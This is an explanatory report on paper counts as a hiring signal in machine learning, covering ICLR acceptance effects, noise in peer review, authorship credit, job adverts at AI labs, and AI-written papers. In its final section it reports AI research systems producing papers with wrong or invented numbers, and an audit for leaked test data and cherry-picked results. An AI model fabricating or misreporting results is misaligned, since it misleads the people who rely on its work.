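Limits on the number of papers that count help people who write a few good ones. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has found stable employment that way. If only the best three count, a new paper helps a candidate only if it is better than their current third best, so researchers have little reason to split one result into several small papers.

Letting applicants choose the papers also means that weak ones don't count against them. Shaw and colleagues mention a stricter suggestion by the computer scientist John Hopcroft, that evaluators pick three papers at random from the CV. An applicant with three excellent papers and nine weak ones would then have a 1 in 220 chance of the committee reading all three excellent ones. Another computer scientist, Brian Randell, suggested limiting how many research articles each person can publish per decade. Either idea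 would discourage padding more than letting applicants choose three papers.

The tests of understanding address a different problem, which is that a paper no longer proves its author understands it. In Pal and Park's model, an applicant can study a field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding them. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a very able applicant, who will have many papers either way, and deep study takes extra effort equivalent to 4. If the department hires only people who pass its test, and everyone who understands the field passes, deep study leaves the applicant with 6. The shortcut is worth 10 times the chance of passing by luck. Deep study is therefore worthwhile only if the test catches at least 40% of the people who don't understand the field.

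The test also has to affect the decision. A department that would hire someone for their papers alone gains nothing from even a perfect test, because it would hire them even if they failed. Pal and Park argue that limits on publication counts help by making departments give less weight to volume.

They also find that a bad outcome can sustain itself. If departments expect everyone to take the shortcut, they treat a pass as luck and don't reward it, so nobody has a reason to study deeply. Pal and Park conclude that departments need to change together and commit in advance. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, argues that committees shouldn't wait for each other. He wants each one to say in this year's job listings what it will reward, and expects consensus to emerge later. Such a listing tells applicants what to work on, but one department's listing is unlikely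 to change how a student spends five years if most other departments still count papers.

Every applicant in Pal and Park's model takes the test, and some with few papers get hired because they pass it. In a real search, the committee usually gives the test at the interview, after it has rejected most people on paper. At Michigan, a chalk talk could have helped at most 38 of the 591 applicants. To help someone with a thin record, a department would have to test understanding before it makes its shortlist. Fortnow suggests that AI could do this by reading every application and holding first interviews. He thinks this would be more thorough than what committees do now, especially for applicants from less familiar universities, but suspects departments would feel queasy about it.

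These rules do little to help someone with no papers. If researchers spent six years on six projects, each with a one in five chance of producing an excellent paper, about 10% of them would end up with three or more papers and could compete with anyone under a three-paper rule. About 26% would end up with none, and the committee could judge them only by their letters and research statements.

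## Does a conference paper help its author get an industry research job?

A conference paper does help, at least at the largest technology companies. Among first-time ICLR submitters, those whose paper was accepted were about four percentage points more likely to end up at one of six big firms than similar people whose paper wasn't. There is much less evidence about newer employers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which say in their job adverts that they accept other kinds of work as proof of research ability.

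### Where authors of AI papers go to work

Miserocchi and colleagues matched authors at 89 computing conferences to their online professional profiles, which gave them the education and job histories of about 150,000 people between 2000 and 2023. They call six companies "top firms": Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

Top firms have been hiring a growing share of new PhDs. Of the researchers who finished a PhD in 2005, about 5% worked at a top firm three years later and 26% had a tenure-track job. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%.

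Each AI paper that a student published before finishing the PhD was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of a first job at a top firm, compared with an average chance of 7.6%. A student with five AI papers was therefore about 3.5 points more likely to get such a job than a student with none who had the same gender, race, university and graduation year. Each AI paper was also associated with a 1 point higher chance of starting as a research scientist and a 0.7 point lower chance of starting as an engineer. Papers in other areas of computing were associated with a slightly lower chance of a top-firm job and a slightly higher chance of a tenure-track one.

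Most PhD graduates who started at a top firm had published few AI papers, 1.6 on average. That average covers two decades of hiring, though, and includes people the firms hired for jobs that had little to do with AI research.

When someone at a company outside the top firms published an AI paper, their chance of moving to a top firm the next year was 1.5 percentage points higher, about double the usual rate.

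None of this proves that papers got anyone a job. Students who already want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers, and a very able student may get both the papers and the job without one causing the other.

### Comparing accepted and rejected authors

The ideal experiment would be to accept papers at random and track what happened to their authors. ICLR comes closer to this than most conferences because it has published every submission since 2017, including the rejected ones, with reviewers' scores and final decisions. Experiments in which the same papers were reviewed twice have also found that chance plays a large part in close decisions.

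Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and were not working at a top firm the year before. ICLR accepted papers from 5,826 of them and rejected papers from 11,963.

ICLR has no cutoff score for acceptance, so a study can't simply compare authors just above the cutoff with those just below it. Reviewers rated papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning "marginally accept". The conference rejected most papers that averaged below 5 and accepted more than 80% of those above 6.5, and the chance of acceptance rose smoothly in between.

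Instead, the researchers made the rejected group resemble the accepted group by giving some rejected authors more weight than others. They estimated each author's chance of acceptance, *p*, from facts such as the paper's most common and lowest review scores, the number of authors, and the author's age, education, earlier papers and recent jobs. Each rejected author then got this weight:

weight = *p* / (1 − *p*)

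A rejected author whose paper had an 80% chance of being accepted counts as four people, and one whose paper had a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The researchers chose the values of *p*, the chance of acceptance, so that the two groups had the same averages on all these facts.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Before any reweighting, the share working at a top firm rose after the conference by about 4.6 percentage points among rejected authors and about 7.0 among accepted authors. The difference, 2.4 points, is the estimated effect of acceptance. This estimate is right only if the two shares would have risen by the same amount if ICLR had treated both groups alike, and the reweighting is meant to make that assumption more believable.

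### How much an acceptance helps

Reweighting raises the estimated effect to 4.4 points. The table shows the results by where authors were the year before the conference. The estimates are imprecise, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Position the year before | Effect on working at a top firm | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside the top firms | 4.4 points | 1.5 to 7.2 |
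| Students and postdocs | 5.7 points | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Staff at other companies | 4.2 points | −1.6 to 9.9 |
| Other university staff | 1.7 points | −0.2 to 3.6 |

The effect is clearest for students and postdocs. About 6% of similar students whose papers ICLR rejected moved to top firms, and an acceptance roughly doubled that rate. But even if the estimate is exactly right, only about 6 in 100 accepted students worked at a top firm because of the acceptance.

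The effect on students also grew with time. It was 1.8 points in the year of the conference and rose from 4.3 to 9.4 points over the next three years. This is surprising because, in the career-concerns theory, one lucky result should matter less as employers see more of a person's work. One likely reason is that many students were still years from finishing their PhDs and couldn't take a full-time job straight away. An early acceptance may also have led to an internship or a better co-author, and so to more papers.

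Some of the benefit may come from attending the conference. Companies pay ICLR between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor it, which gets them a booth and a chance to recruit. Within a year, students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about 1 percentage point more likely to be working for a sponsor outside the six top firms. They were no more likely to join companies that had sponsored ICLR only in the year before or the year after, so meeting recruiters probably helped a little. The same test is hard to do for the top firms because they sponsor almost every year.

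### Men, women and professorships

The long-term benefit at top firms went almost entirely to men. Three years after the conference, male students and postdocs with an accepted paper were 9.4 percentage points more likely to work at a top firm than similar men whose papers ICLR had rejected. For women, the effect was 2.8 points in the first few months, then ranged from −3 to 2 points over the next three years.

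Tenure-track jobs showed the opposite pattern. Women with an accepted paper were 4 percentage points more likely to have one in the year of the conference and 7 points more likely one to two years later. For men, Miserocchi and colleagues found no benefit.

They suggest that universities may have been trying to hire more women. Women with a choice between the two kinds of job may also have chosen universities more often, and the data can't separate these explanations. The unweighted analysis also includes only 218 women with accepted papers, so 7 points is about 15 people.

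One ICLR paper didn't measurably help men who hoped to become professors. University departments may still value papers, but candidates for faculty jobs usually have several, so one acceptance changes their record less.

### How far to trust the estimates

The accepted papers were probably still a little better than the rejected ones. Reweighting reduced the gap in average review scores from 2.1 points to about 0.4, with accepted papers at 6.54 and rejected papers at 6.16. The researchers also paired each accepted author with one similar rejected author, and the 1,263 pairs gave a similar but less precise result. Even in these pairs, a program that predicted acceptance from the reviews would have given the accepted papers a 49% chance and the rejected ones 40%. An employer who read the papers might have noticed the difference, so part of the 4.4 points may reflect better work rather than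 the acceptance itself.

Resubmission biases the estimate in the other direction. A rejected author can revise the paper and send it to ICML or NeurIPS, and some surely had it accepted there within three years. The study therefore compares people who got into ICLR the first time with people who didn't, many of whom soon had another paper. Someone who never publishes may lose more than 4.4 points.

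The job data come from profiles that people write themselves. Authors with a new paper might be more likely to update theirs, which would make more of them appear to have found jobs. The researchers checked whether accepted authors were more likely to list any full-time job and found no difference. People without a profile, or with a name too common to match, are missing from the data.

The estimates also cover only about 5,700 authors, because the 50,994 yearly observations include nine years per person. The reweighting relies heavily on the few rejected authors who had high scores, which is partly why the standard error rose from 0.7 to 1.45 points.

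The estimate covers every author on a paper, and accepted papers had about five. A first author may gain more than 4.4 points and a middle author less, but the study has no separate estimates for them.

Conferences have also grown a lot since 2020. *Reflections on ICLR 2026*, by the trading firm IMC, reports that the number of accepted papers rose by 45% from 2025 to 2026, even though the acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. A lower acceptance rate could make a paper more impressive, but many more applicants now have one. A single paper is probably worth less to an applicant than it was in 2020, because the number of research jobs at these firms is unlikely to have grown as fast as the number of accepted papers.

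### Does the result hold at OpenAI and Anthropic?

The study counts Google DeepMind as a top firm because it belongs to Alphabet, but it counts OpenAI and Anthropic as ordinary companies. If an ICLR paper helped someone get a job at OpenAI, the study would record that person as not having joined a top firm.

The closest thing to a test is Miserocchi and colleagues' finding that, across all authors, there was no significant increase in jobs at ICLR sponsors outside the six top firms. This is weak evidence about any one company. If a small lab would normally hire 1 in 500 of these authors and a paper doubled that chance, the effect would be 0.2 percentage points, far too small to detect with standard errors of this size. Anthropic was also founded in 2021, after everyone in the sample had submitted.

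In the research scientist adverts that the study reproduces, Google and Amazon require a graduate degree in computer science and list publications as a preferred qualification.

OpenAI's *Research Scientist* advert covers research teams across the company and offers $250,000 to $445,000 a year. It asks for a record of new or improved ideas in machine learning, shown by accomplishments such as "first author publications or projects", but doesn't mention a degree. The company also wants people who can choose important problems and carry out long projects on their own. A first-author paper suggests these abilities, unlike a place in the middle of a long author list.

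OpenAI's more specialised job adverts list experience first. The criteria for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, a role on a team that works on using AI to do AI research, start with research or engineering experience in areas such as training and testing language models. The criteria for *Researcher, Alignment Science* also start with hands-on experience, although the job includes producing research that OpenAI can publish.

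Anthropic goes further in playing down credentials. On its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé. About half its technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. These figures include engineers who may never have applied for a research job, so they don't show how many of its researchers arrived without papers. But the company says its engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors on its papers, and it advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers.

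Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an advert for a safety research job, mentions research papers only in a list of things that strong candidates "may also" have. The main list includes significant engineering experience, some experience of contributing to AI experiments and some familiarity with safety research. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, an advert for a job on a team that studies how models work internally, lists a strong record of scientific research in any field, so a physicist could qualify without a machine learning paper. It also lists enjoyment of writing up results "even when they're null".

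A company with thousands of applicants can encourage everyone to apply in its job advert and still interview mostly people with several papers. Acceptance at a top venue very probably still helps at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies want evidence of research ability and a first-author paper is an obvious form of it. Nobody appears to have measured how much it helps, or how often an applicant with a good project and no papers gets an interview.

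### Getting the interview and passing it

*ML Job Interviews* (Sapora, 2026), one applicant's account of looking for a research scientist job after a machine learning PhD, suggests that papers matter mainly for getting an interview. Sapora had four papers as first or joint first author at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, had interned at Apple and had earlier worked as a software engineer at Meta. Sapora received offers from DeepMind, Meta, Cohere, Isomorphic Labs and a start-up.

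Sapora roughly estimates that applicants need three or more first-author papers, plus an internship or a job in industry, to get regular replies from leading labs. In the older data, new PhDs at top firms had far fewer papers, averaging 1.6 AI papers in any author position. The bar has probably risen, but one successful applicant's guess is weak evidence of how much.

Even a publication record above the threshold didn't always lead to an interview. Sapora heard nothing from Anthropic until a former colleague who had just joined made a referral, and never got an interview at the self-driving car company Waymo despite applying every six months throughout the PhD.

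More papers didn't help once a company had offered an interview. The interviewers often hadn't read Sapora's CV. Applicants could expect three to eight technical interviews, in which they might have to solve programming puzzles, find bugs in training code or write parts of a language model from scratch. Sapora knows very impressive researchers who failed because they hadn't prepared, and recommends at least a month of regular study.

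As in a faculty search, the publication list matters most in the first cut. But a company's technical interviews test skills that people can practise without publishing. A researcher who spent three years on a failed project may be just as good at finding bugs in training code as one with four papers. If Sapora's experience is typical, a thin record mostly hurts applicants before the interview, and those who reach the interview compete on nearly equal terms.

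A candidate may get past the initial screening if the employer has already seen them work. Anthropic says that more than 40% of fellows in earlier rounds of its fellowship program received a full-time offer.

### Hires made on code and blog posts

Some employers find people through public work that no conference has reviewed. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, a blog post by a research lead at the nonprofit lab Ai2, describes two recent hires who did not come through careers page applications. The research lead knew of one, Finbarr, through his blog and online reputation. The other, Tyler, sent an unsolicited email with good posts on subjects the lead was working on, and had made meaningful contributions to open-source language model software.

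The author believes that one excellent blog post can show real and rare understanding, but that a single careless AI-written post will get an applicant rejected. Being a middle author on too many papers is a small but clear mark against a junior researcher, because it suggests they have collected projects without going deep into any of them. More publications can therefore make this employer less interested in an applicant.

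*This high school dropout now makes six figures at OpenAI* (Fore, 2026) reports the more extreme case of Gabriel Petersson, who got a job at OpenAI without a college degree or a high school diploma. His case shows that OpenAI doesn't always require formal education.

Code can be easier to check than a paper. Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that decides how to adjust a model's internal numbers as it learns. The work to cite for it is a web post, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), rather than a conference paper. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes in around a year, according to varunneal, who has written about the improvements behind the record runs. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead author, wrote "I only trust speedruns" and sees no link between publishing good-looking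 results about an optimizer and whether it works.

Muon has since worked at a much larger scale. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the leading open models trained with it. An employer can judge the people behind Muon by running the code, timing it and seeing who else uses it, without relying on reviewers' opinions.

This kind of evidence suits only some research. A contest such as a speedrun can rank people by how fast their optimizers are, but it can't assess a definition of what it means for an AI system to accept being switched off. A blog post about that definition persuades only employers who know the subject and have time to read it.

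These cases are also weak evidence of anyone's chances, because they leave out people who wrote good posts and never heard back. The Ai2 author has seen more people succeed through open-source code than through open research groups, but says success through code is still remarkably rare. Most people lack the hardware to contribute meaningful code to popular language model projects, or give up too early. The same author says a researcher without a personal connection needs to write an email showing they have learned from the recipient's work.

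### Publishing less after the move

Miserocchi and colleagues found a 57% fall in publications among people who joined top firms, or less than a third of a paper a year. These researchers had been publishing about 0.5 papers a year at the 89 conferences just before they moved. Five years later, their output had fallen by 0.28 papers a year relative to that of people who took tenure-track jobs. Part of this change came from the professors, whose output dipped after the move and then started growing again.

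The number of AI papers fell by 46%, and the number of other computing papers fell by about 65%. Quality didn't fall in the same way. People at top firms became slightly more likely than the professors to write an AI paper in the top tenth for citations, although they became less likely to publish anything that anyone cited.

The researchers estimate that public research loses about 1,050 AI papers and 2,000 other computing papers each year as a result. They treat this as a rough figure because some people may have published unusually fast just before moving, to get hired. Firms may also be keeping results private, which would explain much of the fall, as would a move towards building products.

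Publishing less can make it harder to change jobs later. Wu (2024) found that industry researchers with a new paper moved between firms more often than co-workers without one. Other companies can learn from a paper what a person has been working on, but they can't see most of what that person does inside the firm. The current employer still knows more than they do. About a quarter of industry researchers' papers matched a patent application from around the same time, a sign that the work was more valuable. The application stayed private for 18 months, so until then a rival could read the paper without knowing that the author's employer had thought the idea worth patenting.

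## How accurately does a paper count measure research ability?

A count of top-venue papers is much better than guessing, but it is a rough measure of research ability for anyone who has made only a few submissions. Reviewers disagree about many papers, some papers take far more work than others, and every co-author gets full credit for the same paper. A large gap between two people after fifteen years probably reflects a difference in ability, but the difference between no papers and two at the end of a PhD may not.

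### Reviewing the same papers twice

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they ran as chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked about 10% of that year's 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

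*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They copied 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who didn't know a second copy existed.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the results | 166 | 882 |
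| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers in 2021, and most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists. If NeurIPS had picked different reviewers, about half of its accepted papers would have been different ones. The 2014 figure is much less certain because the sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between about 38% and 64% of that year's accepted papers would have been accepted again.

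The experiment suggests that employers who give extra weight to papers chosen for a conference talk or "spotlight" should give only a little. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these honours and agreed on only three.

Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because even co-authors disagree about how good their own papers are. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

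Agreement would not prove that the committees were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They argue that inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, which would shut out the same kind of paper every time. If the mistakes vary, an unusual paper that is rejected once still has a chance with different reviewers.

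### Is reviewing less reliable now?

Nobody has run the experiment again since 2021, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) provides a similar estimate for another conference, ICLR, using public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. Huang estimated that differences between papers explained 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, and that differences between reviewers of the same paper explained the rest. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and found that they disagreed about 20% to 25% of the time, with no clear trend over the nine years.

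The simulation probably makes reviewing look more consistent than it is. Reviewers see each other's comments before they settle on final scores, so some of their agreement comes from discussion and would not carry over to a new committee. When Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

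The NeurIPS 2025 chairs acknowledge that growth makes reviewing noisier. Submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and NeurIPS had to recruit more first-time area chairs. The conference chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its pre-discussion value and assigned new area chairs, who had to work out where each discussion would have led. The organisers say decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the area chairs, but it does not show whether a second set of reviewers would have agreed.

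Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that conferences also reject borderline papers because their venues can hold only so many presenters. Some senior area chairs complained publicly about this at NeurIPS 2025, and one anonymously estimated that it affected about 400 papers. The program chairs deny it. According to NeurIPS, the number of accepted papers was comfortably below the venue's capacity, and space played a "negligible role". The chairs haven't published how many papers went from accept to reject in the last stage, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even 400 papers would be only about 7% of those that would otherwise have been accepted, far fewer than the half that would change with new reviewers.

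### No papers or three

Suppose two equally good students each make six submissions during a PhD, and every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance. The chance that a student gets no papers accepted is 0.75⁶, or about 18%. The chance of exactly three acceptances is 20 × 0.25³ × 0.75³, or about 13%, because there are 20 ways to choose which three succeed. The chance that one student has no papers and the other has exactly three is therefore 2 × 0.18 × 0.13, or just under 5%. It rises to 6% if the other student has three or more.

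Six percent matters because an employer sees many applicants. Out of 100 such students, about 18 would have no papers and 17 would have at least three. An employer who interviews only people with at least three papers would miss the 18, who are just as good as the 17.

Now suppose one student is better, with a 35% chance of acceptance per submission against 20% for the other. After six submissions each, the better student has more papers 61% of the time, the weaker one has more 18% of the time, and they tie otherwise. After 24 submissions each, the better student is ahead about 85% of the time and behind about 9% of the time. A count therefore becomes more accurate over a career, but many hiring decisions come at the start of one. Cortes and Lawrence make this point about new researchers and about companies that use top-venue papers in performance reviews, which cover an even shorter period.

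These examples treat every submission as a separate draw. In practice, authors revise a rejected paper and resubmit it, so bad luck often delays publication rather than preventing it. A paper with a 50% chance at each conference has an 88% chance of being accepted within three tries. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that at least 427, about a third, later appeared at another venue or a later NeurIPS. But three tries can take more than a year, too long to help a student who is already applying for jobs.

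Because acceptance is partly luck, submitting more papers can also raise a person's count. Someone who submits twelve papers with a 15% chance each can expect 1.8 acceptances, while someone who submits six better papers with a 25% chance each can expect 1.5. An employer who looks only at the count would prefer the person with the weaker papers. ICML warns that noisy scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky.

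### Reviewers' scores and later influence

Acceptance gives some indication of whether other researchers will use a paper. In *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), rejected ICLR papers had a median of one citation, compared with 12 for accepted papers not selected for a talk or spotlight. Part of the gap arises because people at the conference see the accepted papers and cite them.

Review scores poorly predict which accepted papers will become influential. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of its 414 accepted papers with their citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. For the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. One rejected paper received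 more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Most newer data also show a weak correlation between review scores and citations. For accepted papers, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 at ICLR between 2018 and 2023, and of about 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023. Even at 0.19, scores account for less than 4% of the variation in citations. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.43 among accepted ICLR papers, but also cites an earlier study of ICLR 2020 that found 0.17.

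Citations are a flawed measure because papers in crowded areas get more of them. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) instead used patterns in who cites whom to estimate how disruptive each ICLR paper was. On average, accepted and rejected papers scored almost the same. Rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3%, compared with 9.5% of accepted papers). If that measure is valid, counting acceptances is a weak way to find people who change the direction of a field.

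Authors seem to know more about their own papers than review scores show. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) looked at ICML 2023, where authors with several submissions had ranked them. Of the 22 submissions that later got more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 highly, while the conference accepted 15. These rankings compare papers by the same person, so an employer can't use them to compare applicants. But they support asking applicants to pick their best papers, as some European hiring committees do.

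### How much work goes into one paper

A paper count gives the same weight to a paper that took three years as to one that took three months. In *ICLR Points*, Luo (2025) tried to measure how the effort per paper differs between fields of computing. One ICLR point is the average effort behind one paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS.

Luo had no direct measure of effort and used the number of professors in each field instead. The lists of professors and top conferences came from CSRankings, a website that ranks computing departments, and the list of papers came from the bibliography DBLP. A professor who published in two fields counted as half a professor in each. Luo then divided the number of professors in a field by the number of papers at its top conferences from 2019 to 2023.

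Machine learning had the equivalent of 1,717 professors and 22,851 papers, or 0.075 professors per paper. Algorithms and complexity, the core of theoretical computer science, had 483 professors and 2,121 papers, or 0.228 professors per paper. By this measure, one theory paper counts as much as about three machine learning papers.

| Field | ICLR points per paper |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.83 |
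| Robotics | 0.86 |
| Machine learning | 1.00 |
| Natural language processing | 1.08 |
| Cryptography | 2.48 |
| Algorithms and complexity | 3.03 |
| Computer security | 3.15 |
| Operating systems | 4.31 |
| Programming languages | 5.03 |

By this measure, a candidate with three programming languages papers has done as much as one with fifteen in machine learning. The true difference between the fields is probably smaller. The calculation counts only professors' work, but it counts everyone's papers, including those from company labs without professors. Machine learning has many such labs, which makes its papers look easier to write than they are. Its papers also look too easy if machine learning professors have more students. Luo also assumes that most research effort goes into papers for top conferences, which is wrong for fields that publish in journals.

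A conversion rate between fields reflects both the difficulty of the work and the standards of the venues. In robotics, for example, experiments on physical robots are slow, yet the average paper scores less than a machine learning paper. The three robotics conferences on the list published 11,708 papers in five years, so the low score may reflect how easy they are to get into.

The points can't correct for differences within a field, which matter more to an employer who is hiring only in machine learning. A NeurIPS paper with a difficult proof and a NeurIPS paper that tests an existing model on new questions are both worth 1. Researchers can also deliberately lower the effort per paper. Someone who splits one result into four papers gets four times the count for it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions",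 meaning large batches of papers with small variations on one theme.

Luo also collected the publication records of 57 people who gave job talks at a top-30 computing department in 2024 and 2025, the closest thing to a recent count of what machine learning faculty candidates have published. The AI candidates averaged 16.2 points in total, with a median of 11.7. They averaged 5.3 points for first-author papers alone, equivalent to about five machine learning papers. The sample is small and includes only people who reached the interview stage, so the numbers describe successful applicants and do not set a minimum.

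### Who gets credit

*ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* reports an average of 5.0 authors per paper at ICLR, 4.5 at NeurIPS and 4.4 at ICML across all the years it covers. The three conferences accept around 17,000 papers per cycle, so researchers can add roughly 80,000 entries to their CVs. The averages combine recent papers with some from as far back as 1987, so they can't show how quickly author lists have grown.

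Author lists might grow because sharing authorship raises everyone's paper count. Suppose four students each write one paper a year on their own. If each of them adds the other three as authors in return for some comments on a draft, they each have four papers, though nobody has done noticeably more research. By this count, someone who still works alone now looks a quarter as productive.

Names on submissions are concentrated in a few people. Zhong cites figures for ICLR 2025, where the most prolific author appeared on 42 submissions.

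| Rank among authors | Submissions in any position | As last author | As first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42 | 34 | 7 |
| 25th | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| 50th | 17 | 11 | 3 |
| 100th | 14 | 8 | 3 |

Each column ranks people separately, so the person with 42 submissions may not be the one with 34. Hardly anyone leads more than a few papers at once. The people with very long lists of papers are mostly supervisors or middle authors. Zhong suspects that a limit on submissions per person would mostly lead teams to drop the names of minor contributors. ICLR's 2027 limit of 20 would have affected fewer than 50 people at ICLR 2025.

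The way an employer divides credit among co-authors greatly changes a candidate's score. Luo's AI job candidates averaged 16.2 points when every author got full credit, but only about 3.4 when Luo divided each paper's points equally among its authors. Neither figure is right, because the first author of a five-author paper usually did more than a fifth of the work and the third author may have done much less. Counting only first-author papers avoids this problem, but it is unfair to someone who built the software that five other people's papers depended on.

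### Do early papers predict later ones?

Even an accurate count of past work would have limited use if people's productivity changed a lot. For decades, researchers who study scientific careers described a standard pattern in which output rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. Samuel Way, Allison Morgan, Daniel Larremore and Aaron Clauset tested this pattern in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2017). They traced more than 200,000 publications by 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada.

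Only about a fifth of the professors clearly followed the standard curve of a fast start, a peak and a gentle decline. That share was about the same at prestigious and less prestigious departments. The rest followed many different patterns, so an employer who expects a fast start to lead to the standard curve will be wrong about most people.

Early counts may still be useful, because employers mostly care about how candidates compare with each other, and the one-fifth result is about the shape of a career. One professor can publish more than another at every stage even if their curves are very different. The study also includes only people who became professors, so it can't show what would have happened to those with few early papers who were never hired.

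If people with more early papers publish more later, part of the reason could be that those papers got them better jobs. Way and colleagues found that people at prestigious departments published more overall, and an early acceptance seems to help people get jobs at large technology firms. A lucky first paper could lead to a job at a better-equipped lab, where the person could publish more, and this would make the early count look like a good predictor. A fair test would compare the later work of people whose early papers were barely accepted with that of people whose papers were narrowly rejected.

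### The case for counting

The strongest argument for counting papers is that reviewers' decisions are informative. When two committees reviewed the same papers at NeurIPS 2021, a paper accepted by one had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected. Very few hiring managers could do that well by skimming papers outside their speciality. Reviewers' errors also partly cancel out over many papers, as long as reviewers don't make the same mistake about the same person each time.

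Counting papers is also quick. An employer who can't read every applicant's papers will use some shortcut, so a paper count should be compared with other shortcuts.

The obvious alternatives to counting papers are university prestige and recommendation letters. In computing departments' hiring records, the rank of a person's PhD department already predicted their job better than their productivity did, and a committee that stopped looking at papers might rely on prestige even more. Letters depend on knowing the right people, and their writers exaggerate. A student at an unknown university can submit a paper to NeurIPS without anyone's permission, and the reviewers won't see the student's name or university.

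Blind review doesn't remove bias completely. Reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper, especially if the authors have already posted it online. Huang cites a study of ICLR from 2017 to 2020 that found signs of institutional bias and a gender gap. A student at a famous university also has more help before submitting. A paper count is probably less biased than prestige, but it partly measures the same advantages.

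Acceptances are hard to fake because conferences publish lists of their papers that anyone can check, so cheating has to happen earlier, during review. In 2025, NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' preferences about which papers to review, because some reviewers had formed rings to approve each other's work and others had set up fake accounts. A larger threat to the accuracy of paper counts is that AI tools now make real papers easier to produce, which an employer can't detect by checking a list.

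An employer who wants to keep counting papers can easily reduce some of these errors. Counting only first-author papers removes most of the credit problem, and comparing applicants within the same subfield helps account for differences in effort. Neither step corrects for luck. If an applicant has made six submissions, the employer can find out whether a paper missing from the count was good only by reading it.

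## What happens to the signal when AI can write papers?

A long publication list is weaker evidence of research ability than it used to be, because people can now use AI to produce good papers without understanding them deeply. Employers can respond by testing what applicants understand. But in mathematical models of hiring, applicants with few papers can still lose out to those with many, even when both pass the same test. Much of this argument rests on these models, because nobody appears to have measured how much less an employer can now learn from a machine learning paper.

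### What AI contributes to papers

AI systems now do some research that very few people could do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that a large group of AI agents had found to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pal and Park cite such results as evidence that a person can now do impressive research without the understanding it once required. They used AI in a more ordinary way for their own paper, with one model helping to write code and check their analysis, and two others helping to review and revise the work.

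Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from idea to finished manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 evaluation of an early one, Sakana's AI Scientist. Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers. Models have improved a lot since then, so those failure rates are out of date.

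A finished paper can hide problems in the research behind it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit that checked two research systems for problems such as leaked test data and results picked after the fact. An auditor who saw only the manuscript was right 53.7% of the time. With records of the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. An employer who reads only an applicant's papers doesn't have those records either.

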